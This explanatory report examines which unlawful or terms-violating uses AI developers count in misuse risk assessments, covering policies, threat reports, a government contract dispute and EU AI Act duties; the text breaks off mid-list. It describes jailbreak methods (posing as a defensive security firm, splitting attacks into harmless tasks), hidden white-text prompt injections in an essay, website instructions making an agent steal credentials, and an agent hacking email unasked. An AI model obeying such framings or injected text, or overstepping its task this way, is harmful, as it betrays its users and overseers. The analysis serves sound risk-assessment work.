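# Which unlawful or terms-violating uses count in AI developers' misuse risk assessments

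## What a misuse risk assessment is

A misuse risk assessment is a developer's estimate of how likely people are to cause harm with its AI system and how severe that harm could be. Most developers who make one build general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can write, program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. People can use the same abilities to write fraudulent emails, and a small number of users will want help with something much worse, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a weapon. The developer makes the estimate before releasing the system and keeps revising it once the public has access.

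The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes; "dual-use" means some of those purposes are dangerous.) A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine is a safety problem, but it belongs in a different assessment.

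### Likelihood and severity

"Risk" has a fairly settled meaning here. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines it as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The American guidelines use nearly the same definition. Assessing a risk requires both. Fake delivery messages can be a large risk because they arrive every day, even though they cost most victims a modest sum, and so can a nerve agent attack, which is very unlikely but could kill hundreds.

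Where a developer has numbers, the obvious way to combine the two is to multiply them, and then to add up the results over all the uses it considers:

risk = Σ (likelihood of use *i* × severity of the harm from use *i*), for every use *i* in the set *U*

Neither definition prescribes the multiplication, and the numbers are often unavailable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that AI companies' risk frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative thresholds, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power. The formula is still useful because it shows how the choice of uses affects the total. *U* is the list of uses the developer has decided to consider, and a use missing from that list adds nothing to the total, as if no one would ever try it.

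A developer can start a misuse risk assessment with what the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model helps with, and what harm results. For example, a fraudster who writes to pensioners in the name of their bank has to find names and addresses, write a convincing letter, open an account for the money, and empty it before anyone notices. A chatbot helps him with the letter but hardly at all with the rest. The developer then estimates how many such people there are, how determined they are, what obstacles they already face, and how well they would manage with other tools. The harm that the model adds beyond that baseline is its marginal risk.

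### Who makes the assessment, and when

The developer does most of the assessment itself because it knows the model's design best and decides how the model is first released to others. But other organisations also have relevant information, such as a company that builds a tutoring app on the model, a website that hosts the model for download, outside evaluators, and government agencies with secret knowledge of weapons. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or clearly more of both than the others.

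Most of this remains voluntary, but a few jurisdictions, including the EU, have begun to write parts of it into law. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet that duty. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and those that sign accept a timetable. They must consider misuse along with other dangers, such as loss of human control over a model.

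The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers draw up their threat profiles before training begins, drawing on what people have already done with similar models. As development proceeds, signatories of the European code run lighter tests, often automatic ones, at trigger points they have set in advance, such as a date, an amount of computing or a widening of access. In the full assessment, which comes before release, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats these steps. CSET describes the same process as due before a significant update.

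After release, the developer monitors how people use the model. Its findings or a serious incident can lead it to do a deeper assessment or repeat the whole process. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include those that lead to a death or to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also says that forecasters should compare their past predictions with the actual effects of earlier models.

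Misuse risk assessments inform developers' decisions, most importantly whether to release a model. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, Meta would not release a model rated "high" and would stop developing one rated "critical". More often, a developer releases a model with conditions. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A developer can also restrict access by starting with a small group of users, or by offering the model only through its own online service, where it can still withdraw access. It largely loses that option once the public can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests a margin of safety, because people keep learning how to misuse a model after its release,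 and a wider margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

The developer then writes up what it found. Developers now commonly publish test results in a "system card", which also describes how they trained the system and what its limits are. Under the European code, the regulator receives a full report on each model, but the public may see little of it. CSET criticises the code for requiring signatories to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

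Signatories of the code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, but they set that level themselves. More generally, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. The outcome of an assessment therefore depends a good deal on how the developer frames it, including which uses it covers.

### Usage policies, safeguards, jailbreaks and red-teaming

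Four terms come up constantly in this work, and the fraudster with his bank letters can illustrate all of them.

A usage policy is the part of a provider's terms that lists what users may not do with the system. For example, it might forbid them to pose as a bank. Developers commonly publish one with a new model, sometimes called an "acceptable use policy". On its own, the policy restrains only people who are willing to obey it or who fear what the provider will do if they don't.

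A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. For example, the developer has trained the chatbot to refuse when the fraudster asks for a letter in the name of a high-street bank. Other safeguards include filters that block harmful requests or answers, monitoring, and closing accounts.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to stop. For example, a fraudster might paste in text from a forum to get a chatbot to write a letter it had just refused to write. He has an ordinary account and has not broken into the system. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore classes jailbreaks, along with breaches of the terms of service, as "unauthorized use", and keeps "unauthorized access" for intruders who had no right to be in the system. Jailbreaks matter to the assessment because attacks on safeguards still succeed at a relatively high rate, though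 less often than they used to, as Bengio and colleagues report.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it cause or assist harm. Before release, the developer might pay a retired fraud investigator to spend a week trying to get the chatbot to write fake bank letters, using any method she can think of. If she succeeds, the developer knows the chatbot can be misused this way. Failure is less conclusive, since another tester with more time, better tools or different instructions might have succeeded.

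### One chatbot, two assessments

Suppose a small company has built a chatbot that writes letters. It expects a million users in the first year, and it has decided that it will release the product if the expected harm stays below £1 million a year. Its usage policy forbids impersonation. (All of the figures here are invented.)

One member of staff assesses only permitted uses. Most permitted letters, such as job applications, condolences and complaints about a boiler, are harmless. Some hurt people, such as a one-sided review that drives some customers away from a café. She expects 2,000 such cases, each doing about £50 of harm, for a total of £100,000. That is a tenth of the limit, so she recommends release.

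A colleague assesses all likely uses. He accepts her £100,000 and adds the damage from people who will ignore the policy. Based on similar products and the chatbot's existing safeguards, he expects 400 users to do £10,000 of damage each by sending fraudulent letters in a bank's name. That adds £4 million, for a total of £4.1 million, more than four times the limit. He recommends delaying the product until the company has better safeguards, or offering it at first only to businesses whose identity it has checked.

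Both assessors looked at the same chatbot, applied the same limit and agreed on the facts. She did not deny that the fraudsters exist, but left them out because the terms forbid what they do. Her choice affects the company's safeguards as well as the release date. By his figures, the company would have to prevent more than three quarters of the fraud to get under the limit, so he has a reason to ask for a better filter and a way to tell whether it is good enough. Her assessment gives the company no reason to build a filter.

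Real documents also vary in scope, though less starkly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes sexual images of real people made without their consent among the misuses that developers should manage, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared concentrate on weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and give less emphasis to such images. A company may deal with those images under another procedure.

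Anyone drawing up the list has to decide two things. The first is whether a use belongs in the assessment when the law forbids it or when the provider's own terms do, since the two prohibitions often overlap but are not the same. The second is how to treat a forbidden use that will probably stop. For example, the letter-writing company might have an update due in three months that should end most of the fake bank letters. It could count a full year of fraud, three months of it, or none.

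A misuse risk assessment needs to include some prohibited uses, because counting only permitted ones would leave out the weapons, cyberattacks and images of child abuse for which the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its guidelines. But nobody can list every conceivable use of a model that does almost anything, and the far-fetched entries would take time and attention away from the likely ones.

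## Unlawful, prohibited and harmful uses, and the lists that sort them

A developer that cannot list every use of its model needs some way of sorting them, and uses are commonly described as unlawful, prohibited or harmful. An unlawful use breaks the law of the place where it happens, a prohibited use breaks the provider's terms, and a harmful use leaves somebody worse off. Faking bank letters is all three, which makes it easy to treat the words as interchangeable.

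The letter-writing company forbids only impersonation, and such a short policy makes it easy to see that a use can be unlawful, prohibited or harmful without being all three. Each row below describes something a customer might write with the chatbot.

| Letter | Unlawful | Prohibited | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter in a bank's name that empties a pensioner's account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threats to a former partner | Yes | No | Yes |
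| A cruel joke on a widower, in the name of an old friend | No | Yes | Yes |
| A one-sided review that drives customers away from a café | No | No | Yes |
| A note in a police officer's name that gets a neighbour to turn his music down | Yes | Yes | No |
| A leaflet criticising the king, in a country where that is a crime | Yes | No | No |
| A party invitation in the name of the Bank of England | No | Yes | No |
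| A letter of condolence | No | No | No |

Some answers in the first column are open to dispute because laws vary from country to country. Many real policies also ban illegal activity in general, which would make the threats and the leaflet prohibited uses too. That ban would not make the leaflet's author any more dangerous.

Only the last column adds to the total in a risk assessment. The law and the terms still affect how often a harmful use happens, because some people obey them and others fear the consequences of breaking them. But they are a poor guide to whether a use is harmful.

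### Misuse, accidents and an agent's own acts

Risks can also be sorted by intent. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs), and they count loss of control over an AI system as a malfunction.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants an AI agent, a system that can take actions on a computer as well as write, to collect payment on an overdue invoice. If he tells it to break into the customer's email, he is misusing it. If it misreads the invoice and sends reminders to the wrong customer, that is an accident. The agent might also break into the email when he had asked only for a polite reminder. That break-in would be harmful and unlawful, but no user requested it, and closing the shopkeeper's account would not prevent similar ones.

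The developer has to assess all of these, but with different evidence. The number of users who want to read other people's email has little bearing on how often an agent will do it unasked. Some cases are mixed. If the shopkeeper has seen the agent break into email before and sends it out again because the method works, he has become a misuser, whatever he instructs it to do.

### Four test cases

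The first case is a man who wants to make a chemical weapon. After a chatbot refuses to help him, he copies a jailbreak from a forum and gets part of an answer. The chatbot's terms of use forbid this, and so does the law in most countries, at least once he starts to act on the advice. Very few people are like him, but the harm he intends could be enormous. It is hard to decide how to count someone who is so rare and has to get past a safeguard first.

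In the second case, an eleven-year-old girl signs up for a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner. The minimum age is eighteen, so she enters a false year of birth. She has broken the terms but probably no law, and she means no harm to anyone, though she could be harmed herself. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse as deliberate use to cause harm, which excludes her. She does fit the broader idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers any use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary knowledge of how people behave. A provider could expect some children to lie about their age. They need no jailbreak to do so, and there may be thousands of them.

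In the third case, a university researcher opens several accounts under false names to test whether she can get past a chatbot's filters. The terms forbid both the accounts and the attempts, and whether she also breaks the law depends on where she lives. Her tests hurt nobody, but an assessor who treated every breach of the terms as harm would count them as harmful. If she reports the weaknesses she finds, the developer can fix them, although publishing a method too early might help the man with the chemical weapon.

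The fourth is a government agency that uses a model to track its own citizens' movements in bulk. This is legal in the country but violates the provider's terms. The agency is a paying customer with its own lawyers, and it can argue that a private company should not be stricter than the legislature. This argument has already reached the American courts.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude became the subject of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

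Anthropic had given the Department a separate usage policy, looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Department asked the model to do.

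In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop all the restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". The following January, in an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also required that models be free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

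Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that mass domestic surveillance is legal, to the extent that it is, only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but on his account a powerful model could cause harm by assembling these lawfully purchased records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for the whole population.

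His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. That is chiefly a worry about accidents. The worry about surveillance was also partly about accidents, since Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A misuse assessment would count the surveillance that officials mean to carry out, while an assessment of malfunctions would cover the unintended collection and weapons that pick the wrong target.

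The Department argued that the law already sets the limits and that the President and his appointees should decide what to do within them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. President Trump wrote that the company wanted the Department to obey Anthropic's terms of service instead of the Constitution. In a memo justifying the government's response, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of terms that would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law". Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

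Instead, on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that this label had historically been reserved for US adversaries, and that it would go to court.

Anthropic brought two cases because the Department had relied on two statutes, and it has won one and lost the other. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that the Department had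 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and not because of its public advocacy.

The courts also read some of the same evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the appeals court relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The Department argued that people could die if a model did that during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the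 administration opposed the request on 18 November.

Neither court had to decide how much harm mass surveillance would do, but an assessor would. If she counted only permitted uses, she would leave out mass surveillance because Anthropic's terms forbid it. If she counted only unlawful uses, she would leave out any mass surveillance the law allows. If Amodei is right about the danger of such surveillance, both methods would omit that danger.

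The government has since adopted the legal limit as its own policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires them to respect constitutional protections and privacy law. The ban does not cover surveillance that is lawful and authorised. The memorandum also directs the agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent them from using an AI system they depend on.

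### Four policies on surveillance

Other developers draw the line on surveillance elsewhere. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department just after Anthropic's talks broke down. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists mass domestic surveillance as one of OpenAI's three red lines. However, the published contract language allows the Department to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Because that wording is broader than the red line, OpenAI relies on technical control. It runs the models in the cloud, behind its own safeguards, and says this lets it check independently whether anyone crosses the lines.

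Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the company's claim to have prevented domestic mass surveillance misleading at best. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which draws on some readers' study of national security law, argues that the existing rules have wide loopholes and that the Department can change many of them at will. OpenAI's head of national security answered that the phrase was meant to refer to the law at the time of signing. That would address later changes to the rules, but not existing loopholes.

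Google and Meta use other tests in their general policies. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, though Google may make exceptions where the public benefit is large enough. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a model family released in 2025, forbids users from collecting private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so.

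An agency that has lawfully bought the location records of a million residents might ask a model to identify everyone who attended a protest. Anthropic's terms for the Department would forbid this if it amounts to mass surveillance, which it probably does. Google's would forbid it because the residents did not consent. The relevant clause in Meta's policy would allow it if the agency has the legal right to the data, although other parts of the policy, such as a ban on espionage, might not. Under OpenAI's contract, the answer depends on what the law permits and how OpenAI applies its own red line. The residents are equally exposed in every case, but an assessor who took the list of harmful uses from each company's policy would get a different answer for each company.

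### Lists made from rules, tests and incidents

Besides its own policy, a developer can consult taxonomies that researchers have built for general use. The contents of these taxonomies depend heavily on what the researchers started from.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 types of risk that companies or governments had already named. According to a companion paper, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), researchers compiled the list by hand from eight government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They grouped the 314 types into 45 categories, those into 16, and those into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

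Such a list helps a developer catch omissions by showing what its competitors and several governments chose to forbid. But the list includes a harm only after someone has written a rule or policy about it, and new harms usually appear before the rules do. The method also lets in uses that do little harm but that some government dislikes, which could include the leaflet about the king if one of the governments had a rule against it.

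MLCommons, an industry consortium, designed its list of hazards for testing. Version 1.0 of its benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), sorts test prompts into 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and privacy. A tester puts the prompts to a chatbot, and an automatic evaluator marks the answers. Because the categories describe hazards, they can include answers that break no law, such as bad medical advice or, in some places, encouragement to self-harm.

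The prompts in that version are single questions, so the benchmark cannot measure harm that builds up over a long conversation. The eleven-year-old may exchange messages with her companion for six months without any single message failing a test. A score also doesn't measure how many people will ask for something dangerous. Failing on weapons or on defamation shows a weakness in a model, but the developer has to use other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

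*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) sorts about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by what people did and what they wanted. In about nine in ten incidents, people exploited the systems' ordinary capabilities, such as imitating a voice or producing a realistic picture. In the rest, they attacked the systems themselves, for example by jailbreaking them. The most common aim was to sway public opinion (27%), followed by making money from content (21%) and fraud (18%).

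These counts are dated, because they come from a period before agents could do much. They also depend on what reporters noticed. Reporters will cover a fake video of a politician, but they may never hear about a pensioner who has lost her savings and is too embarrassed to tell even her family. The study gives no percentage for what may be its most useful finding here, that some of the misuse was not plainly malicious and did not clearly break the tools' terms. A list made only from prohibitions would have missed that misuse. But a list of incidents can't include the first AI-assisted nerve agent attack until it has happened.

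A developer therefore does better to combine the lists than to choose one. Lists based on rules are the most likely to include weapons advice, those based on incidents are good at turning up ordinary fraud, and those based on hazard categories can catch bad answers that nobody has complained about yet. All of them can easily miss the child, because the danger comes from her age and her months of use.

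### What developers' threat reports record

Developers hold some of the best evidence of misuse because they can read what people type on their services. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of this evidence in threat reports, which describe accounts they have closed and what the account holders were doing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Much of the material again concerns covert propaganda, scams and hacking. Users who appeared to have links to the Chinese government also asked for help with proposals for monitoring social media and for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. This is the fourth test case, set in a different country. The work may well have been lawful in China, but it broke OpenAI's terms, so the company closed the accounts.

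Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then extort money from them. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. Another user, who had few technical skills, used it to develop ransomware, which he sold to other criminals.

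The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. This was misuse even though the agent did most of the hacking, because the operators wanted the break-ins and directed the agent towards them.

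The operators did need a simple jailbreak. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Others needed less. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model refused direct requests from a group writing malicious software, so the group asked for ordinary pieces of code that it could assemble elsewhere. A propagandist who wants a post translated, or a fake job applicant who wants a better CV, may have no safeguard to circumvent. The 2025 reports describe such methods case by case and do not give the overall share of misuse that needed a jailbreak, so developers should be wary of assuming that every misuser must first defeat a safeguard.

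These reports also cover only the accounts that a company noticed, investigated and chose to write about, so they are less likely to include careful criminals than careless ones. People who download a model and run it on their own computers do not appear. The Department of Defense would not appear either if it broke Anthropic's terms, because the company cannot see the department's prompts. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2026 and judged that harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail were well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remained limited.

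Threat reports are good evidence that the misuses they describe happen, but much weaker evidence that other misuses don't. The number of cases they contain can't be used to estimate how often a misuse happens.

### Can the developer draw its own boundary?

One objection to letting usage policies determine what an assessment covers is that developers write those policies, so they could exclude their own risks from the assessment. The letter-writing company has already done this once, when its ban on impersonation allowed its first assessor to leave out £4 million of fraud. If the boiler complaints ever became nasty, the company could ban those too, and the estimate would fall again even if the letters stayed the same.

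Assessing only prohibited uses would not help either, because a developer could shorten its list by permitting more. Permissions can also change readily with the customer. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and other work that its commercial terms restrict. The company may have had good reasons to trust one customer more than another, but a given attack would have the same effect on its target under either set of terms. The law is harder for a developer to rewrite, but sometimes the customer is a government that also writes the rules, a worry Astral Codex Ten raised about OpenAI's contract.

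A developer could fairly reply that its terms have some effect, since some users obey them. The Department spent months trying to get Anthropic to drop its two remaining restrictions, which it probably would not have done if contract terms had no effect. The people who draft a policy have also usually thought hard about what could go wrong, and ignoring their work would be wasteful.

These points are true, but they don't require the developer to leave prohibited uses out of its assessment. It can use its policy as a first draft of the list of uses, check that draft against outside taxonomies and known incidents, and then lower its likelihood estimate for any use the policy deters. If the letter-writing company bans threatening letters, it should lower its estimate of the harm from threats only by as much as the ban and its enforcement will prevent.

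## When the law requires an assessment to cover foreseeable misuse

A developer that starts its assessment from its own policy can still stop there and leave out any prohibited uses that would make its product look dangerous. Some laws limit this, including the EU's AI Act, which borrows the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from product safety law. The phrase plainly covers careless use, but it is less clear whether it covers deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

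### From machine guards to AI

Suppose a factory buys a metal press that stops whenever someone opens its guard. Opening and closing the guard slows the work, so an operator tapes down the guard's switch. The instructions forbid this, and his employer might dismiss him for it. The designer still has to plan for it, because operators under pressure are known to do such things.

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 wrote this expectation into law. It defined reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a machine in a way not intended in its instructions, but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and it required guards that are not easy to bypass. ISO 12100, an international standard on machine safety, gives examples of such behaviour, including carelessness, reflex reactions when a machine malfunctions, taking the easiest way to do a job, and giving in to pressure to keep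 production running.

An operator who uses tape to defeat a machine guard does so on purpose, knowing what the guard is for, even though he doesn't want to hurt anyone. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, covers this kind of misuse, since a note to its definition of foreseeable misuse explains that it can be intentional or unintentional.

The examples in ISO 12100 do not include sabotage, but newer product law goes further. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive, requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and the risks call for it. EU lawmakers therefore accept that malice can be foreseeable, although they did not mention it a year later in the AI Act's definition of misuse.

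### The AI Act's definition and duty

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The definition also covers departures that may come from "interaction with other systems", such as a second AI system. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation.

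Under these definitions, a use that the provider's instructions forbid falls outside the intended purpose, so it can count as misuse. The provider therefore can't cite the ban as a reason to leave that use out of the assessment.

Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge when people use the system as intended and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is one step in a risk management process that must continue throughout the system's life.

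Under *Recital 65* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider should cover uses that its instructions do not provide for but that can reasonably be expected to result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the system's characteristics. That phrase comes from the Machinery Directive. The provider should also describe in the instructions any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, so that the organisations using the system can take it into account.

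The duty has limits. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point to Article 9(3), which confines the whole process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The recital adds that providers should not have to give the system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. This is an odd fit for chatbots, because training the model to refuse is one of their standard safeguards. However, the recital limits only what a provider must do about a foreseeable misuse, and the provider must still evaluate the risk.

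The duty is also limited to "high-risk" systems. These are mostly safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, and systems meant for use in one of eight sensitive areas, including education and the administration of justice. A chatbot that writes letters for the public would not normally count as high-risk.

No provider has to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

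General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because people can use them to mark exams or help judges, though their providers seldom say they are meant for either. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the material shows that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises how well its chatbot marks essays could not avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a term that forbids teachers to use it.

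The draft concerns which systems are high-risk, and the Commission could still change it. Still, it suggests that the Commission will disregard a prohibition when the provider has strong reason to expect people to ignore it.

### Is a jailbreak foreseeable misuse?

An AI system that marks school essays would be high-risk because it evaluates students. Suppose pupils submit their work through their own accounts. A tired teacher accepts every mark without reading the essays. A sixteen-year-old adds an instruction to award full marks at the bottom of his essay, in white text that the system can read but his teacher can't see. A classmate uses the same trick to make the system reveal other pupils' records so he can blackmail them.

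The teacher's habit is a textbook example of foreseeable misuse. Both boys have used a jailbreak, and the argument that Article 9(2)(b) covers them runs as follows:

1. A jailbreak gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to stop, so it is a use outside the intended purpose.
2. The definition covers any such use that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. It contains no exception for deliberate or malicious behaviour.
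3. Providers know that people attempt jailbreaks and that some succeed, so attempting one is reasonably foreseeable human behaviour.
4. The provider must therefore estimate and evaluate the risks from jailbreaks, at least where it could reasonably reduce them through design or information.

The premise about intended purpose is easy to accept for the two boys, because a school's marking system isn't meant to let pupils award themselves full marks. It is harder to apply when the attacker never uses the system himself. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an attack in which instructions hidden in a website caused Antigravity, a Google AI agent, to steal a user's credentials and code. The user might have been using Antigravity as Google intended. The definition may still cover such attacks because it includes "interaction with other systems", but a lawyer could dispute whether a web page is a system.

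A provider also doesn't need to foresee the specific tricks that nobody has invented yet. The designer of the press can't know whether an operator will use tape or a magnet, but she can expect somebody to try something. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on safeguards still succeed fairly often, so it is hard for an AI provider to claim surprise when one does.

The remaining premise is that malicious behaviour counts as the relevant kind of "human behaviour". The phrase could instead cover error and habit, as it mostly did for machinery, and leave malice to other rules. The recital's phrase "readily predictable" fits a tired teacher's behaviour better than a blackmailer's. Lawmakers also mentioned malice when they meant to include it, both in the Machinery Regulation and elsewhere in the AI Act, where Recital 110 lists "intentional misuse" among the risks of the most capable general-purpose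 models.

Article 15(5) also covers attacks separately, requiring high-risk systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". A defender of the narrow reading could argue that lawmakers would have had no reason to write this second rule if Article 9 already dealt with every attacker.

*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, lends this reading some support. It divides malicious use into nine kinds and finds that the Act covers only one, state surveillance and oppression, fairly extensively. Four kinds, including fraud and cyberattacks, are partly covered, and four, including chemical and biological weapons, have almost no direct coverage. The limited coverage was partly deliberate, because fraud, hacking and weapons-making were already crimes and lawmakers did not want to regulate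 them twice.

But the contrary reading doesn't easily explain the case of the sixteen-year-old, who acts neither by mistake nor out of malice. He is more like the press operator than the teacher or the blackmailer. If "readily predictable human behaviour" includes taping down a switch, it should include cheating at school. And once deliberate evasion counts, the provider could exclude the blackmailer only by sorting identical jailbreaks by motive, which it usually can't see.

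Article 15(5) doesn't clearly fill the gap either. It concerns "unauthorised third parties", and both boys have accounts that the school gave them. It also requires providers to make systems resistant to attack, which they can do without estimating how much harm successful attacks would do. That estimate is the point of Article 9(2)(b), so the two provisions can apply to the same jailbreak without duplicating each other.

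Elcano also finds that people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes fall outside the Act's duties on users, so the Act relies on developers and providers to limit what malicious individuals can do. If providers could leave those individuals out of their risk assessments, nobody with duties under the Act would have to consider them.

Gardhouse and colleagues assume the broader reading, without arguing for it, when they discuss malicious misuse. They treat Article 9's duty on foreseeable misuse as a partial remedy for Article 15's narrow list of attacks. Elcano warns that "reasonably foreseeable" can be interpreted in many ways and expects some companies to exploit the vagueness.

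"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" seems better read to include jailbreaks, at least those that are common, easy or already public. A provider that has read about a trick on a forum can't plausibly call it unforeseeable just because the person using it has bad motives. The case for including an attack weakens as the attack becomes more elaborate, because the word "reasonably" must exclude something. For example, the provider of an exam-marking system could fairly leave out a year-long attack by a foreign intelligence service.

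### How the Code of Practice covers malicious users

Most of this argument does not arise for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, because Article 55 of the Act requires them to assess systemic risks, including those from the use of a model. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues defines "use" as use by the company that signs the code or by anyone else, and does not limit it to permitted use.

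artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the timetable. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. A company that follows the code has good evidence of compliance, but the code itself warns that this evidence is not conclusive.

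Signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks". One is loss of human control over a model, which can happen without any misuse. The others are:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
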